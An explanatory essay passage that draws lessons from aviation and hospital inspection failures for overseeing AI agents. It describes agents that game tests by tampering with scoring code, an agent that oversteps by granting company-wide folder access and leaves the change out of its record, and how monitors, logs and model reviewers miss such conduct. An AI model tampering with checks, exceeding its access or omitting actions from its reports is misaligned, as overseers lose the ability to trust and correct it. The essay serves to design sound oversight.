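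Adding another inspector with the same belief hardly helps. If each inspector independently misses 95% of the belief-based errors, about 36 still escape. A mediocre inspector who doesn't share the belief, but misses 40% of all errors, would let only 20 through. So when one reviewer already shares the worker's assumptions, it makes sense to look for a second who doesn't, even if that reviewer is less skilled.

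A functional check that detects 90% of bad results, regardless of their cause, would miss only about four of the 39 remaining errors. At Huntington, the belief that the tension could be set without the rest of the procedure would not have changed the angle on the travel board.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The same calculation applies when a company has one AI model check another's work. The models' developers may have trained them on much of the same text and in similar ways.

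In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlapped, using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to have more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

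Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore probably helps, but less than one might hope. It may help least among the strongest models, which people most want to use.

The 60% can't be used directly in the formula because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the formula needs the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer would approve. Reviewing also differs from answering a question, because the reviewer can see the work and sometimes its results. A model that would have made the same error might notice it when it conflicts with a log. But the model might also be more likely to accept a wrong answer that is already written out.

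Models that judge other models' output can also favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models scoring summaries, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, could tell their own from those written by people or other models better than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models also favoured it more.

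Goel, Strüber and colleagues extended this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how similar two models were by the overlap in their mistakes, allowing for agreement by chance. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so the bias extended beyond a model's own output. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models grew more capable.

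These experiments used models that newer ones have surpassed, and most of the tasks were much shorter than an agent's job. They give good reason to doubt that a second model is independent, but they don't give the miss rate for any particular pair of agent and reviewer. An operator can estimate that rate by collecting real agent errors that were found without the reviewer's help and counting how many the reviewer misses. Planted errors are easier to collect, but most will be of kinds that somebody has already thought of. Even real errors leave out those that nobody has found, so the true miss rate is probably higher than the estimate.

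### Five kinds of independence

Using another model as the reviewer separates it from the worker in one respect, but the two can still share context, instructions, evidence and incentives.

| What they may share | At Huntington | With AI agents | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two people, but the same belief about the procedure | The same model, or two with similar training | Use another model family and test it on the agent's real errors |
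| Context | The inspector helped decide which steps to skip | The reviewer starts by reading the agent's reasoning | Start from the user's request and a record of the changes |
| Instructions | One manual, unclear about when the whole procedure applied | Two prompts with the same omission | Write the reviewer's checklist separately, from the original requirements |
| Evidence | Nobody measured the elevators' angle while moving the column | The reviewer sees only output that the agent selected | Let the reviewer query the system itself |
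| Incentive | A fault would have reflected on the inspector's own advice | Both score well when the job is finished | Reward the reviewer for real errors found, with a penalty for false alarms |

The entry on the inspector's incentive is an inference. Someone who has just advised a colleague to skip a step has a reason not to reconsider that advice. But investigators did not find that the inspector passed the work to protect himself, and he seems to have believed it was good.

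Context is the hardest of these to get right, because a reviewer can also know too little. In October 2003 the crew of another Beechcraft 1900D, operated by CommutAir, abandoned a take-off because the control column would not move back. While replacing a part in the cockpit, a mechanic had removed the elevator trim wheel, which pilots use to hold the nose at a chosen angle, and had put it back out of alignment. The NTSB reports that nobody had recorded the wheel's removal. The inspector did not test the trim because he did not know the job had involved it.

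So a reviewing model that starts in an empty session needs the user's request and a record of what the agent disturbed, as well as the finished result. It can then choose what to check before it reads the agent's explanation. The explanation is still worth reading afterwards, since it may account for something that looks wrong.

Better instructions can help even when the model stays the same, as they did with FaithDetector. But a checklist can also pass on an error. If one person writes both the agent's instructions and the reviewer's checklist, and forgets that a customer table has a backup copy, both models will ignore the copy.

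Using separate evidence is often the easiest improvement. Suppose an agent changes a setting on a server and pastes the output of a command that shows the new value. The command may have read the setting from a file, while the running program still uses the old value. Ten different models could read that output and agree that the change worked, but a single request to the running program would show the old value. The Huntington recorder had a similar flaw because it measured the column's position accurately but didn't measure the elevators directly.

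### When a functional check can replace a second reader

A functional check doesn't depend on a judgment about which steps were necessary, so it works well alongside a reviewer who may share the worker's beliefs. It can replace the reviewer if it covers every failure that would cause serious harm. To do that, it has to measure the result where it matters, compare it with a value that somebody set beforehand, and fail when the work is bad.

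It is easy to neglect the value that a test result should be compared with. After replacing parts of the elevator trim on a Colgan Air Beechcraft in August 2003, mechanics moved the small trim panels on the tail through their full range and saw nothing wrong. This test confirmed the range of movement but not its direction. The manual didn't describe in detail how to verify that the panels moved in the commanded direction, and the NTSB warned that without those details, they could move the wrong way and nobody would notice.

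A functional check works well for many agent jobs. If an agent converts 10,000 prices from dollars to euros, a separate program can recalculate each price from the original data and list the differences. If that program uses the right exchange rate and rounding rule, it will catch wrong amounts more reliably than a model reading the code.

But the recalculation would not reveal that the agent had left a password in a log file or broken a rule against working on the live database. It would also miss an error in handling a rarely used currency if the data didn't include that currency. These failures resemble the unlocked cable fitting, which works on the day of the test. Someone has to look for them, or the operator has to write a separate check for each.

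The shared misunderstanding can also get into the test. If the agent wrongly believes that prices exclude tax and writes a test on the same assumption, the test will pass however often anyone runs it. The test's expected values should come from the user's requirements or from examples that the user has confirmed. The travel limits in the Beechcraft manual were independent in this way, because the manufacturer had set them long before anyone in Huntington worked on the cables.

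### When the agent can influence the test

A mechanic could misread a travel board but could hardly move its degree marks, whereas an AI agent may be able to edit its own test. It may also recognise the test data and write code that works only on those cases, or find the correct answers in a file the test uses. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described models that achieved impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task set-up.

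A pass then no longer shows that the agent did the work. The agent's success rate also depends on how the scorer treats cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an agent attempts 100 jobs. It completes 50 properly, passes 30 by tampering with the test, and fails 20. Its success rate is 80% if every pass counts, 50% if tampering counts as failure, and 71% (50 out of 70) if the scorer discards the tampered runs. A company deciding whether to let the agent work without inspection should use the 50% figure, because the agent did not do the work the company asked for in the other 50 jobs.

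The operator can make tampering much harder by keeping the test and its expected answers where the agent can neither read nor change them. A separate system can run the test on a clean copy of the finished work and write the result straight into the record. Some of the test cases should be new to the agent. If the agent needs tests to develop the software, it can have its own set, but passing those should not count as the functional check.

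None of this guarantees that the agent passed legitimately, so for important work someone should still check how it passed. This check can be much narrower than a full review, covering changes to test files, special treatment of particular inputs, and attempts to reach the scoring system. If the reviewer finds any of these, the work has to be corrected and the functional check repeated with a test the agent has not touched.

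## Alaska 1282 (2024): no record was opened, so no inspection took place

The Boeing 737-9 that lost a piece of its fuselage over Oregon on 5 January 2024 had been with its airline for about three months. Investigators found no sign that the airline had worked on the part that came off. The error was made at the factory. Airline maintenance rules do not apply there, but Boeing uses a similar system of written instructions, sign-offs and inspections. The inspection that should have caught the error depended on a worker first opening a record, and nobody opened one.

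### The flight and the bolts

The part was a mid exit door plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high that fills the space where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the left plug tore away six minutes after the aircraft left Portland, as it climbed through about 14,830 feet. The crew returned to Portland and landed. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

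Twelve fittings hold the plug against cabin pressure. It can move outward only after sliding up past them, and four bolts stop it from sliding up. All four were missing. Over earlier flights, the plug had moved upward by fractions of an inch, which a pilot walking around the aircraft could not have seen.

Boeing's engineers found that either of the two lower bolts alone would have held the plug in place. But opening the plug requires removing all four bolts, so forgetting the one step of reinstalling them eliminated that redundancy.

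### Twenty days in the factory

Spirit AeroSystems supplied the fuselage to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the plug and bolts in place. On 1 September 2023, Boeing workers found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. A Spirit supplier had installed them, so Spirit's staff at Renton had to fix them.

On 6 September, a Spirit contractor signed that he had replaced the rivets. The same day, Boeing's quality staff recorded that somebody had "just painted over" them. The contractor later said he had confused the aircraft with another. Boeing caught this false sign-off quickly because the rivets had a repair order, which an inspector had to check.

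Spirit needed the plug open to replace the rivets properly, and only Boeing's door team could open it. On 17 September, someone wrote "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first" in Boeing's messaging tool for following up on production problems. At 7 a.m. the next day, someone posted there that, according to the door manager, a mechanic was opening the door. The plug was open before 11 a.m., but nobody had written the removal record.

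The one member of the door team who normally opened these plugs had about 25 years' experience and was on leave on 18 and 19 September. None of the door staff on duty on the 18th had ever opened one. Nobody who gave evidence said they knew who had opened the plug on this aircraft. Boeing's security cameras might have shown who did, but the company kept recordings for only 30 days.

The plug was still open just after 5 p.m. on 19 September. At about 6.39 p.m., workers discussing the cabin interior exchanged a photograph that happened to show the plug closed. Three of the four bolt positions are visible, and all three are empty. Only the door team could close a plug, and none of its members were on duty that evening.

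On 20 September, a quality inspector gave the final sign-off to the work plan under which the bad rivets had been found. She told investigators that she had not looked at the aircraft. She had confirmed that all the steps for the rivet repair had signatures. By then the cabin's sidewall covered the plug.

There was one other chance to find the empty holes. When workers leave part of a plan for later, Boeing's procedure has them mark every step that somebody must repeat, but here they signed off everything except the last step. If they had marked the steps correctly, somebody would have checked the area again for faults such as open holes, and the NTSB thinks this might have exposed the missing bolts.

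### What the missing record would have done

A Boeing worker opens a removal record in the production system before disturbing a part that inspectors have already accepted. The record cancels the earlier acceptance. It lists the steps for restoring the part, specifies who has to sign for each, and ends with a final quality sign-off. It also attaches to the work plan, which nobody can close while the record is open.

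With a removal record, whoever closed the plug would have had an instruction to refit the bolts, and an inspector would have had to check them. Without the record, there was neither an instruction nor an inspection. The plug's original acceptance, from before anyone took the bolts out, still stood. The inspector at Renton had no sign that there was anything to look for, whereas the night supervisor at Houston in 1991 had at least a blank card, which could be misread.

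Boeing's inspectors were separate from its mechanics, so a second person would have checked the bolts if a record had been opened. But opening the record was usually left to the person who did the removal, so the independent inspection depended on the worker whose work it was meant to check.

### Why nobody opened it

Nobody knows who opened the plug, so the NTSB could not establish why that person made no record. It looked instead at what made the omission likely.

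The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long. It linked to other instructions and had more text on when a record was unnecessary than on when one was required. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive said that whenever people failed to follow it, the company added a clarification, which made it harder to follow.

Workers also had few chances to practise. Between 2022 and September 2023, the factory recorded opening these plugs on only six aircraft, while building at least 30 aircraft a month. New members of the door team learned from experienced colleagues, without a list of tasks to master or a record of what they had done.

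Boeing and the FAA knew that removals were a problem. The instruction came up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, and the FAA accepted each of Boeing's remedies. But in the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors listed 68 alleged violations at Renton and never cited the instruction. In the press release *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

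The length of the instruction may explain less than it seems to about why no record was opened. All five door-team members whom investigators interviewed had made removal records before. Even the least experienced understood that removing hardware generally required one, and the message of 17 September had given the rule in a single line. A shorter instruction would help people who are unsure of the rule, but not someone who knows it and forgets, or who assumes that a colleague has already made the record.

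It is also hard to say how often this happened. In January 2024, Boeing searched its production records and found 62 occasions since 2018 when workers had opened or removed one of these plugs, each with a removal record. But the search could only find openings that somebody had recorded. Inspecting the aircraft gave better evidence. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of this type until their plugs had been inspected, and every plug checked had its bolts.

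### What Boeing has changed

Boeing revised the instruction in June 2024 and added training on when a removal record is necessary. Only people who have had that training can now open a record in its production system. This should improve the records, but an untrained worker can still remove bolts, and now has to find someone else to open the record.

Under a change the FAA approved in November 2024, every new aircraft with these plugs gets an inspection of the bolts on both sides, whether or not anyone has recorded opening a plug.

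Boeing and Spirit have also redesigned the plug. Two extra devices would hold it in place even without the bolts, and workers could not fit the sidewall until those devices were engaged. Removed bolts would hang on cords, so anyone looking could see they were out. In June 2025, an NTSB investigator said the engineering was complete and that Boeing expected to start fitting the new design to new aircraft in 2026, with a service bulletin for existing ones to follow (FlightGlobal, 2025). It is unclear whether the FAA has since certified the design. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, a web page updated in July 2026, lists more training and simpler work plans among the company's measures.

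### When the agent decides what gets inspected

Suppose a company requires a person to inspect every change to access rights that an AI agent enters in its task record. The agent is repairing a sales report that has stopped running. It finds that the report can't read a folder, so it gives the whole company access to that folder. It also fixes an unrelated bug and enters only the bug fix. Nobody inspects the access change because the agent didn't record it. Everything the agent wrote is true, unlike the signature for the seals at Eastern, so a tool like FaithDetector, which checks the claims in a report, would find no false claims.

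The harness could make the entries instead, as it could for unfinished work. That removes the agent's discretion, but the harness can leave things out too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its refusal. In 19 of one set of 28 runs, it dropped replies from the record for this or one other reason. The refused calls never ran, so the record left out attempts rather than changes, but nobody reading it could have known that anything was missing.

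Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader would notice an omission. They altered a harness so that it left one of the model's replies out of its record, then asked two models whether each record was a faithful account of the run. Neither model could tell the incomplete records from the complete ones. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 complete ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 complete ones.

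### Why a log cannot show its own gaps

Better readers would not solve this, as Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves with a simple argument. Suppose a company says that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent's log shows two emails, both approved. There are two possible histories behind that log:

- The agent sent only those two emails, and the company's claim is true.
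- The agent also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log, and the claim is false.

The log is identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. Since the claim is true in the first case and false in the second, the only verdict that is correct in both is that the question can't be settled from the log alone.

The argument assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never invent them. This is generous, since invented entries would make the log worth even less. It also assumes that an independent record is accurate about whatever passes through it, and that neither the agent nor its team can change that record. The operator of a real system has to establish how far that last condition holds.

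#### Emails checked against the mail gateway

Zhao gives the invented example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval or which records to check. Zhao therefore narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the exact file beforehand.

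Three systems hold relevant records. The agent has its log. The authorisation server, which issues permissions, records who approved what. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records each delivery and a fingerprint of the attachment (a short code that changes if the file changes).

| Email | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | The server recorded a person's approval for this recipient and file. Four seconds later, the gateway delivered a matching email. | Met the policy |
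| Second | The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log is complete and shows no approval for it. | Broke the policy |
| Third | The agent's log mentions no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but it isn't in the agent's log. The server shows no approval. | Undecidable |

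The second email is enough to disprove the firm's claim for the whole month. To prove the claim, the firm would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to an approval. A single mismatch therefore justifies opening an inspection, and the remaining deliveries still need checking even if a few match.

Counting the third email as a violation would be a mistake, because the approval may have existed and been lost with the server's log. The firm should report the lost log as a separate fault.

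The fourth email is the closest parallel to the door plug. The agent's log would pass an audit on its own, and only the gateway shows that something is missing. But the gateway can't show who sent the email. The agent may have used a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have been using the same account. The gateway could distinguish these explanations if it also recorded which program sent each email. This ambiguity is a good reason to give every agent its own account.

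### A protected record can still be incomplete

Companies often answer doubts about agents with signed or "tamper-proof" logs. These logs usually use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. If somebody later edits an entry, the fingerprints after it stop matching. Whoever controls the log could still rebuild the whole chain, so an outside party needs to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint for comparison.

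This protects only what someone has written in the log. If Boeing had protected every record in its production system this way, the door plug would still have left the factory without bolts, because nobody had ever created a removal record.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a coding harness. They added a hash chain over its record and made it falsify that record, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times. They also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

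Complete records also need protection, because an accurate database log is little use if the agent can edit it afterwards. But rules tend to require protection before completeness. Zhao notes that one draft internet standard on agents' identities and permissions requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum list of fields omits details such as an email's recipient. Zhao wants such guidance to require a named second source of records for each kind of consequential action, and routine comparison of the two sources.

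### Where an independent record can come from

Most companies already run systems that record some of what an agent does. Each covers only part of the work.

| System | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, which keeps successive versions of a project's files | Each saved change, with its time and the account that made it | Changes outside the project, and edits that nobody saved to it |
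| Database log | The changes the database accepted | The reason for a change, and often which records somebody merely read |
| Mail gateway | The recipient, time and attachment of each email | Messages sent another way, such as through a web form |
| Authorisation server | Who approved a permission, and for what | Whether the agent used it, and what the person approving it understood |

An agent with administrator rights may be able to switch off the database log or rewrite a project's history. The operator should therefore send each log to a system that the agent's account can't reach, and close any route around the gateway.

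#### Letting a mismatch open the inspection

With such a record, the operator no longer has to rely on the agent to trigger an inspection. A small program can use a shared identifier to look up each event from the independent record in the agent's task record. If an event has no matching entry, the program opens one marked "unexplained", assigns it to a named person, and keeps the job from closing until that person resolves it. In the sales report example, the storage system's log would show the change to the folder, and the program would find no matching entry in the task record.

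The program should also check that every change the agent has entered in its record reached the database. If one didn't, the work either did not happen or happened somewhere else.

Boeing had the data for such a comparison. On the morning of 18 September, its messaging tool contained a report that a mechanic was opening the door, but its production system had no removal record. Anyone who compared the two systems that day could have asked for the record while the plug was still open. Investigators rebuilt the timeline months later from those messages, badge logs, texts and photographs. Early comparison matters because independent records expire, as the security video had by the time of the accident.

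Dai and colleagues tested automatic comparison on coding agents. Their system kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded every message between harness and model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. They altered copies of the harness's records by removing, changing or inventing one item in each. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It correctly flagged 15 of those 84 for material that SWE-agent had left out.

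An earlier test shows that the rules need tuning. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but, under the exceptions defined in advance, also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool result of a run, which never goes back to the model. After the researchers added more exceptions, one false alarm remained. An operator who skips this work could send inspectors too many false alarms to handle. The test runs lasted seven minutes or less, so a job lasting several days may produce mismatches that nobody has seen yet.

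The source of the ledger's information also matters. In another experiment, the researchers had the harness change a failed test to a pass before the model saw it. The messages in the ledger then contained the same false result as the harness's record. But the ledger had also logged the test program's exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

#### What the comparison cannot see

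An independent record shows that something happened, and sometimes who approved it, but not whether the work was done well. If somebody at Renton had noticed the unrecorded opening, an inspector would still have had to look at the bolts, and one who only checked signatures would have passed them. Similarly, a gateway's record can show that the agent sent an approved file to an approved address, but not that the file was free of confidential names.

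The comparison also misses any action that leaves no trace in either record. For the few things that could do serious harm, the operator can copy Boeing's change of November 2024 and inspect them at the end of every job, whatever the records show. A program could list everyone who has access to the customer data before the agent starts and again when it finishes, and send any difference to a person. That would catch the open folder even if no log had recorded it. It would not catch access that the agent granted and withdrew between the two checks, or an email it had already sent. The company still needs a record of those actions made at the time.

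## How many errors a second person catches

A mismatch between two records can show an inspector where to look, but the inspector still has to notice what is wrong there. Accident investigations can't show how often inspectors succeed, because an error they catch usually leaves nothing to investigate.

The catch rate is the share of errors reaching an inspector that the inspector finds. Airlines rarely know how many errors reach the inspector, because an error that nobody notices and that does no harm goes unrecorded. Most of the evidence from maintenance is therefore about how people sign and what they miss. Hospitals and laboratories have come closer to measuring the catch rate.

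### What engineers admit to

In late 1998 Australia's air safety investigators sent a questionnaire to about 4,600 licensed maintenance engineers. *Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey*, by Hobbs and Williamson, reports the results from the 1,359 people who replied. Respondents marked how often they had committed each of 48 shortcuts and mistakes in the past year or so. The table shows the results for five of them as percentages of respondents, leaving out the few who marked an item as not relevant.

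| Action | Never | Very rarely | Occasionally | Often or very often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed for someone else's job without checking it | 39.5 | 27.7 | 19.7 | 10.7 |
| Signed off a task before its completion | 66.3 | 24.0 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Skipped a required functional check or engine run for lack of time | 66.0 | 20.9 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| Disconnected something to make a job easier, without recording it | 25.2 | 35.8 | 27.5 | 8.9 |
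| Corrected another engineer's error without recording it, to keep them out of trouble | 33.2 | 35.9 | 23.7 | 3.8 |

About 58% of respondents had signed for a colleague's job without checking it. That is a share of people, not of signatures, and someone who signs thousands of entries a year and does this "very rarely" may still be a good checker. The 11% who did it often or very often are more worrying. The question covered any signature on someone else's behalf, so the answers don't show how often people skip a formal inspection.

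One respondent described having to certify work for colleagues who had no licence for that type of aircraft. One of them had taken out only some of a panel's screws, lifted the edge and looked behind it with a torch. When the respondent came to sign, the access stands were gone, and from the ground he could see only the top row of screws. The panel looked secure, so he signed. Another engineer and the pilot also missed the fault before the flight, and the panel was gone when the aircraft landed. If all three looked from the ground, the second and third checks added almost nothing to the first.

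The last row of the table shows that second people do catch errors, often informally. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had found and fixed a colleague's mistake without recording it. According to ATSB (2001), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the survey, engineers had officially reported 88% of the incidents that damaged an aircraft, but only half of the less serious ones, such as an error that somebody found and corrected. Official records therefore omit successful checks more often than failed ones, and a catch rate based on them would be too low.

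The survey is old, only 29% of the engineers replied, and they were describing their own misconduct from memory. Many probably understated it, but engineers with a grievance about their workplace may have been more likely to reply.

### What the first signature means

An inspector also needs to know what the mechanic's signature certifies. For *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000) collected 286 questionnaires from technicians at four companies under European rules, just after the technicians had finished a task. In 34% of cases the technician had not followed the official procedure. The most common reasons were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker one (43%).

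Some of these departures may have been harmless, or even improvements. In separate interviews, some technicians said they signed to certify that the aircraft was airworthy, not that they had followed the procedure. Managers expected them to follow it, but often acknowledged that work would be hugely delayed if everyone followed it to the letter. An inspector who shares the technicians' view can pass a job in good conscience without asking which steps were done, in which case the second signature adds only another opinion that the aircraft is fit to fly.

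Hiring the inspector from another company might not help much. Across four companies that managed safety in very different ways, 30% to 47% of technicians reported departures from procedure, and the differences between companies were small enough to be due to chance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that technicians share a professional culture whoever employs them. Audits were also unlikely to reveal the departures. At two of the companies, auditors examined documents and facilities but did not watch anyone work.

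*Failure to Follow* (Werfelman, 2022) cites an FAA report that departures from procedure play a part in up to 87% of safety events in maintenance. Investigators look much harder for departures once something has gone wrong, so the gap between 87% and 34% doesn't show that departures cause most of these events.

### Why incident reports can't give the rate

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Aircraft Maintenance Incident Analysis* (2015) covers 2,733 maintenance reports from 2005 to 2011. It counts 75 installation errors on small aircraft and attributes nine of them to poor duplicate inspection. The small-aircraft reports include cases where mechanics connected flight controls in reverse and a second person passed the work.

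Nine of the 75 jobs (12%) involved a missed error, but the share of errors that duplicate inspections miss can't be calculated from these reports. Many of the jobs may not have required a duplicate inspection, and errors that an inspector catches before the flight seldom become reports. The nine misses are consistent with a catch rate of 10% if inspectors caught only one similar error in those years, or 99% if they caught 891.

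The reports also don't usually explain why an inspection failed. An earlier study, the CAA's *Aircraft Maintenance Incident Analysis* (2009), reviewed 3,982 reports on larger jets and found it almost impossible to identify underlying causes from the reports alone. Of the 21 high-risk events that involved maintenance errors, nine had a separate accident investigation, and only three of those investigations explained in detail how the error came about.

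One case in the later study shows that a clean record can be weak evidence that work was done correctly. During a routine check in 2011, maintenance staff found safety pins still in the inflation bottles of all four escape slides on an aircraft, so none of the slides would have inflated in an emergency. An engineer had certified the installation, and the CAA wondered whether this was "blind stamping", meaning that he signed because he trusted the mechanics to have done the job properly. The error had gone unnoticed because covers hid the pins once the slides were installed and nobody had needed a slide since.

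Hobbs (2008) writes in *An overview of human factors in aviation maintenance* that most maintenance errors probably have no consequences, although precise statistics don't exist. An airline could therefore have poor inspectors for years and still have a good safety record.

Watching people work avoids some of these problems. For *The development and deployment of a maintenance operations safety survey*, seven expert observers watched colleagues carry out 56 routine checks at four stations. To compare inspectors directly, Spencer, Schurman and colleagues had twelve experienced inspectors examine the same areas of one Boeing 737 with the same job cards for an FAA research programme, so that differences in their findings would come from the inspectors. But they were looking for defects in an ageing aircraft rather than a colleague's recent mistakes. *Human Factors and the Reliability of Airframe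 Visual Inspection* (Drury and Spencer, 1997) described studies of how reliably people inspect aircraft by eye as "still rare".

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals have a second nurse check high-risk medicines, so researchers can watch thousands of double checks in one place. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers 5,140 doses given by 298 nurses at a children's hospital. Observers recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know how the checks were done then compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

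Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but in 92.5% of cases the first nurse "primed" the second by sharing information that could influence the answer, such as the dose she had worked out. Only 36 doses (1%) received an independent check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher.

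The check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these checked doses, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. A nurse who asks for a check because she is unsure may get a more careful one. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so the checked doses may also have differed in other ways.

The study is good evidence against double checks as nurses normally do them, but its 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works.

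Experiments with planted errors measure the catch rate more directly. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking. Each pair treated a simulated patient in a scenario with two planted errors.

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check |
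|---|---|---|
| Dose wrong for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong vial of medicine | 54% | 100% |

Double checking helped with both errors, although with so few pairs the size of the benefit is very uncertain. It may matter more that every double-checking pair noticed the wrong vial, which they could read on the label, while two-thirds missed the wrong dose, which they could find only by recalculating it from the patient's weight. A second person seems to be much better at noticing a visible mistake than at redoing the first person's thinking.

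None of these percentages applies directly to aircraft maintenance. A nurse can hold the whole result of the task in her hand, but a mechanic's work may be behind a panel. The inspector of a required item also has special training and authority, while the second nurse is usually a colleague who has interrupted her own work. The effect of priming should occur there too, because it comes from how the two people talk to each other.

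### Does a second check make the first worker careless?

Critics of double checks argue that people take less care when they know someone else will look. An engineer in the Australian survey described a small example in which two people were preparing an aircraft for departure. Each assumed the other had removed a pin that disconnects the nose-wheel steering, and the pilot found he could not steer.

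Laboratory experiments support the worry. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system with a partner checked it less often than people who worked alone. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half received boards that a robot had already inspected, with its findings marked. Late in the experiment, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

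Both groups examined nearly all of each board, took similar time and rated their effort as high. The people who worked with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. So the time an inspector spends at the aircraft, or a reviewer spends with a file open, is weak evidence of attention.

There is less evidence on the objection that the first worker takes less care because they trust the second, since the robot experiment concerns the second checker's trust in the first. In the nurses' trial, pairs who double-checked found more errors, so any loss of care was smaller than the benefit. Required checks showed no clear benefit at the children's hospital, but the first nurse may have relaxed, or the primed second nurse may have contributed little.

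If an inspector catches 80% of errors, the worker would have to make five times as many errors for the two together to let through as many as one careful worker alone. If the inspector catches only 10%, a rise of about 11% in the worker's errors cancels the benefit. The objection is therefore strong only against checks that catch very few errors.

Having the worker sign last, as in Europe, reduces the risk. Telling workers what inspectors find in their work would also help. After a silent correction like those in the Australian survey, the person who made the mistake may never hear about it.

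An operator can keep an AI agent from relying on a reviewer by leaving the review out of its instructions. The people working with the agent can still become less careful. For example, a developer who knows that a colleague will review the agent's code may write a vaguer request and skim the result.

### People who approve agents' actions

Anthropic reported in its 2026 post on auto mode for Claude Code that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users are reviewing requests carefully or rubber-stamping them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. Another reviewer could refuse 70 harmless requests and approve the remaining 93%, including all 10 harmful ones. To judge reviewers, an operator would need to know how often they approve requests they should refuse.

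Experienced users often stop approving individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched to watching the agent and stepping in. That may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action.

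Code review is closer to an aircraft inspection, because the reviewer looks at finished work before it goes into use. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code for public software projects. Project maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of similar requests written by people, and about 55% of the accepted ones went in without further changes. Maintainers evidently do more than sign, but they may reject good code that they don't want and accept code with faults they haven't seen, so the acceptance rate has the same limitation as the 93%.

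Careful review is harder when there are more changes to review. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), from Faros AI, compared software teams with high and low use of AI. The high-use teams merged 98% more pull requests, and their reviews took 91% longer. This is a correlation, and it comes from a company that sells tools for measuring the work of software teams. The longer reviews may also reflect queues as much as extra reading. If the number of changes doubles and the team adds no reviewers, reviewers must spend less time on each change, let changes wait longer, or work longer days.

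### What makes an inspection find errors

The results from the nurses and the robot experiment both suggest that the inspector should make their own check before seeing the first person's answer. For the wrong dose, this means calculating the correct dose from the patient's weight. Someone reviewing an agent's proposed refund can work out the right amount from the order before looking at the agent's figure.

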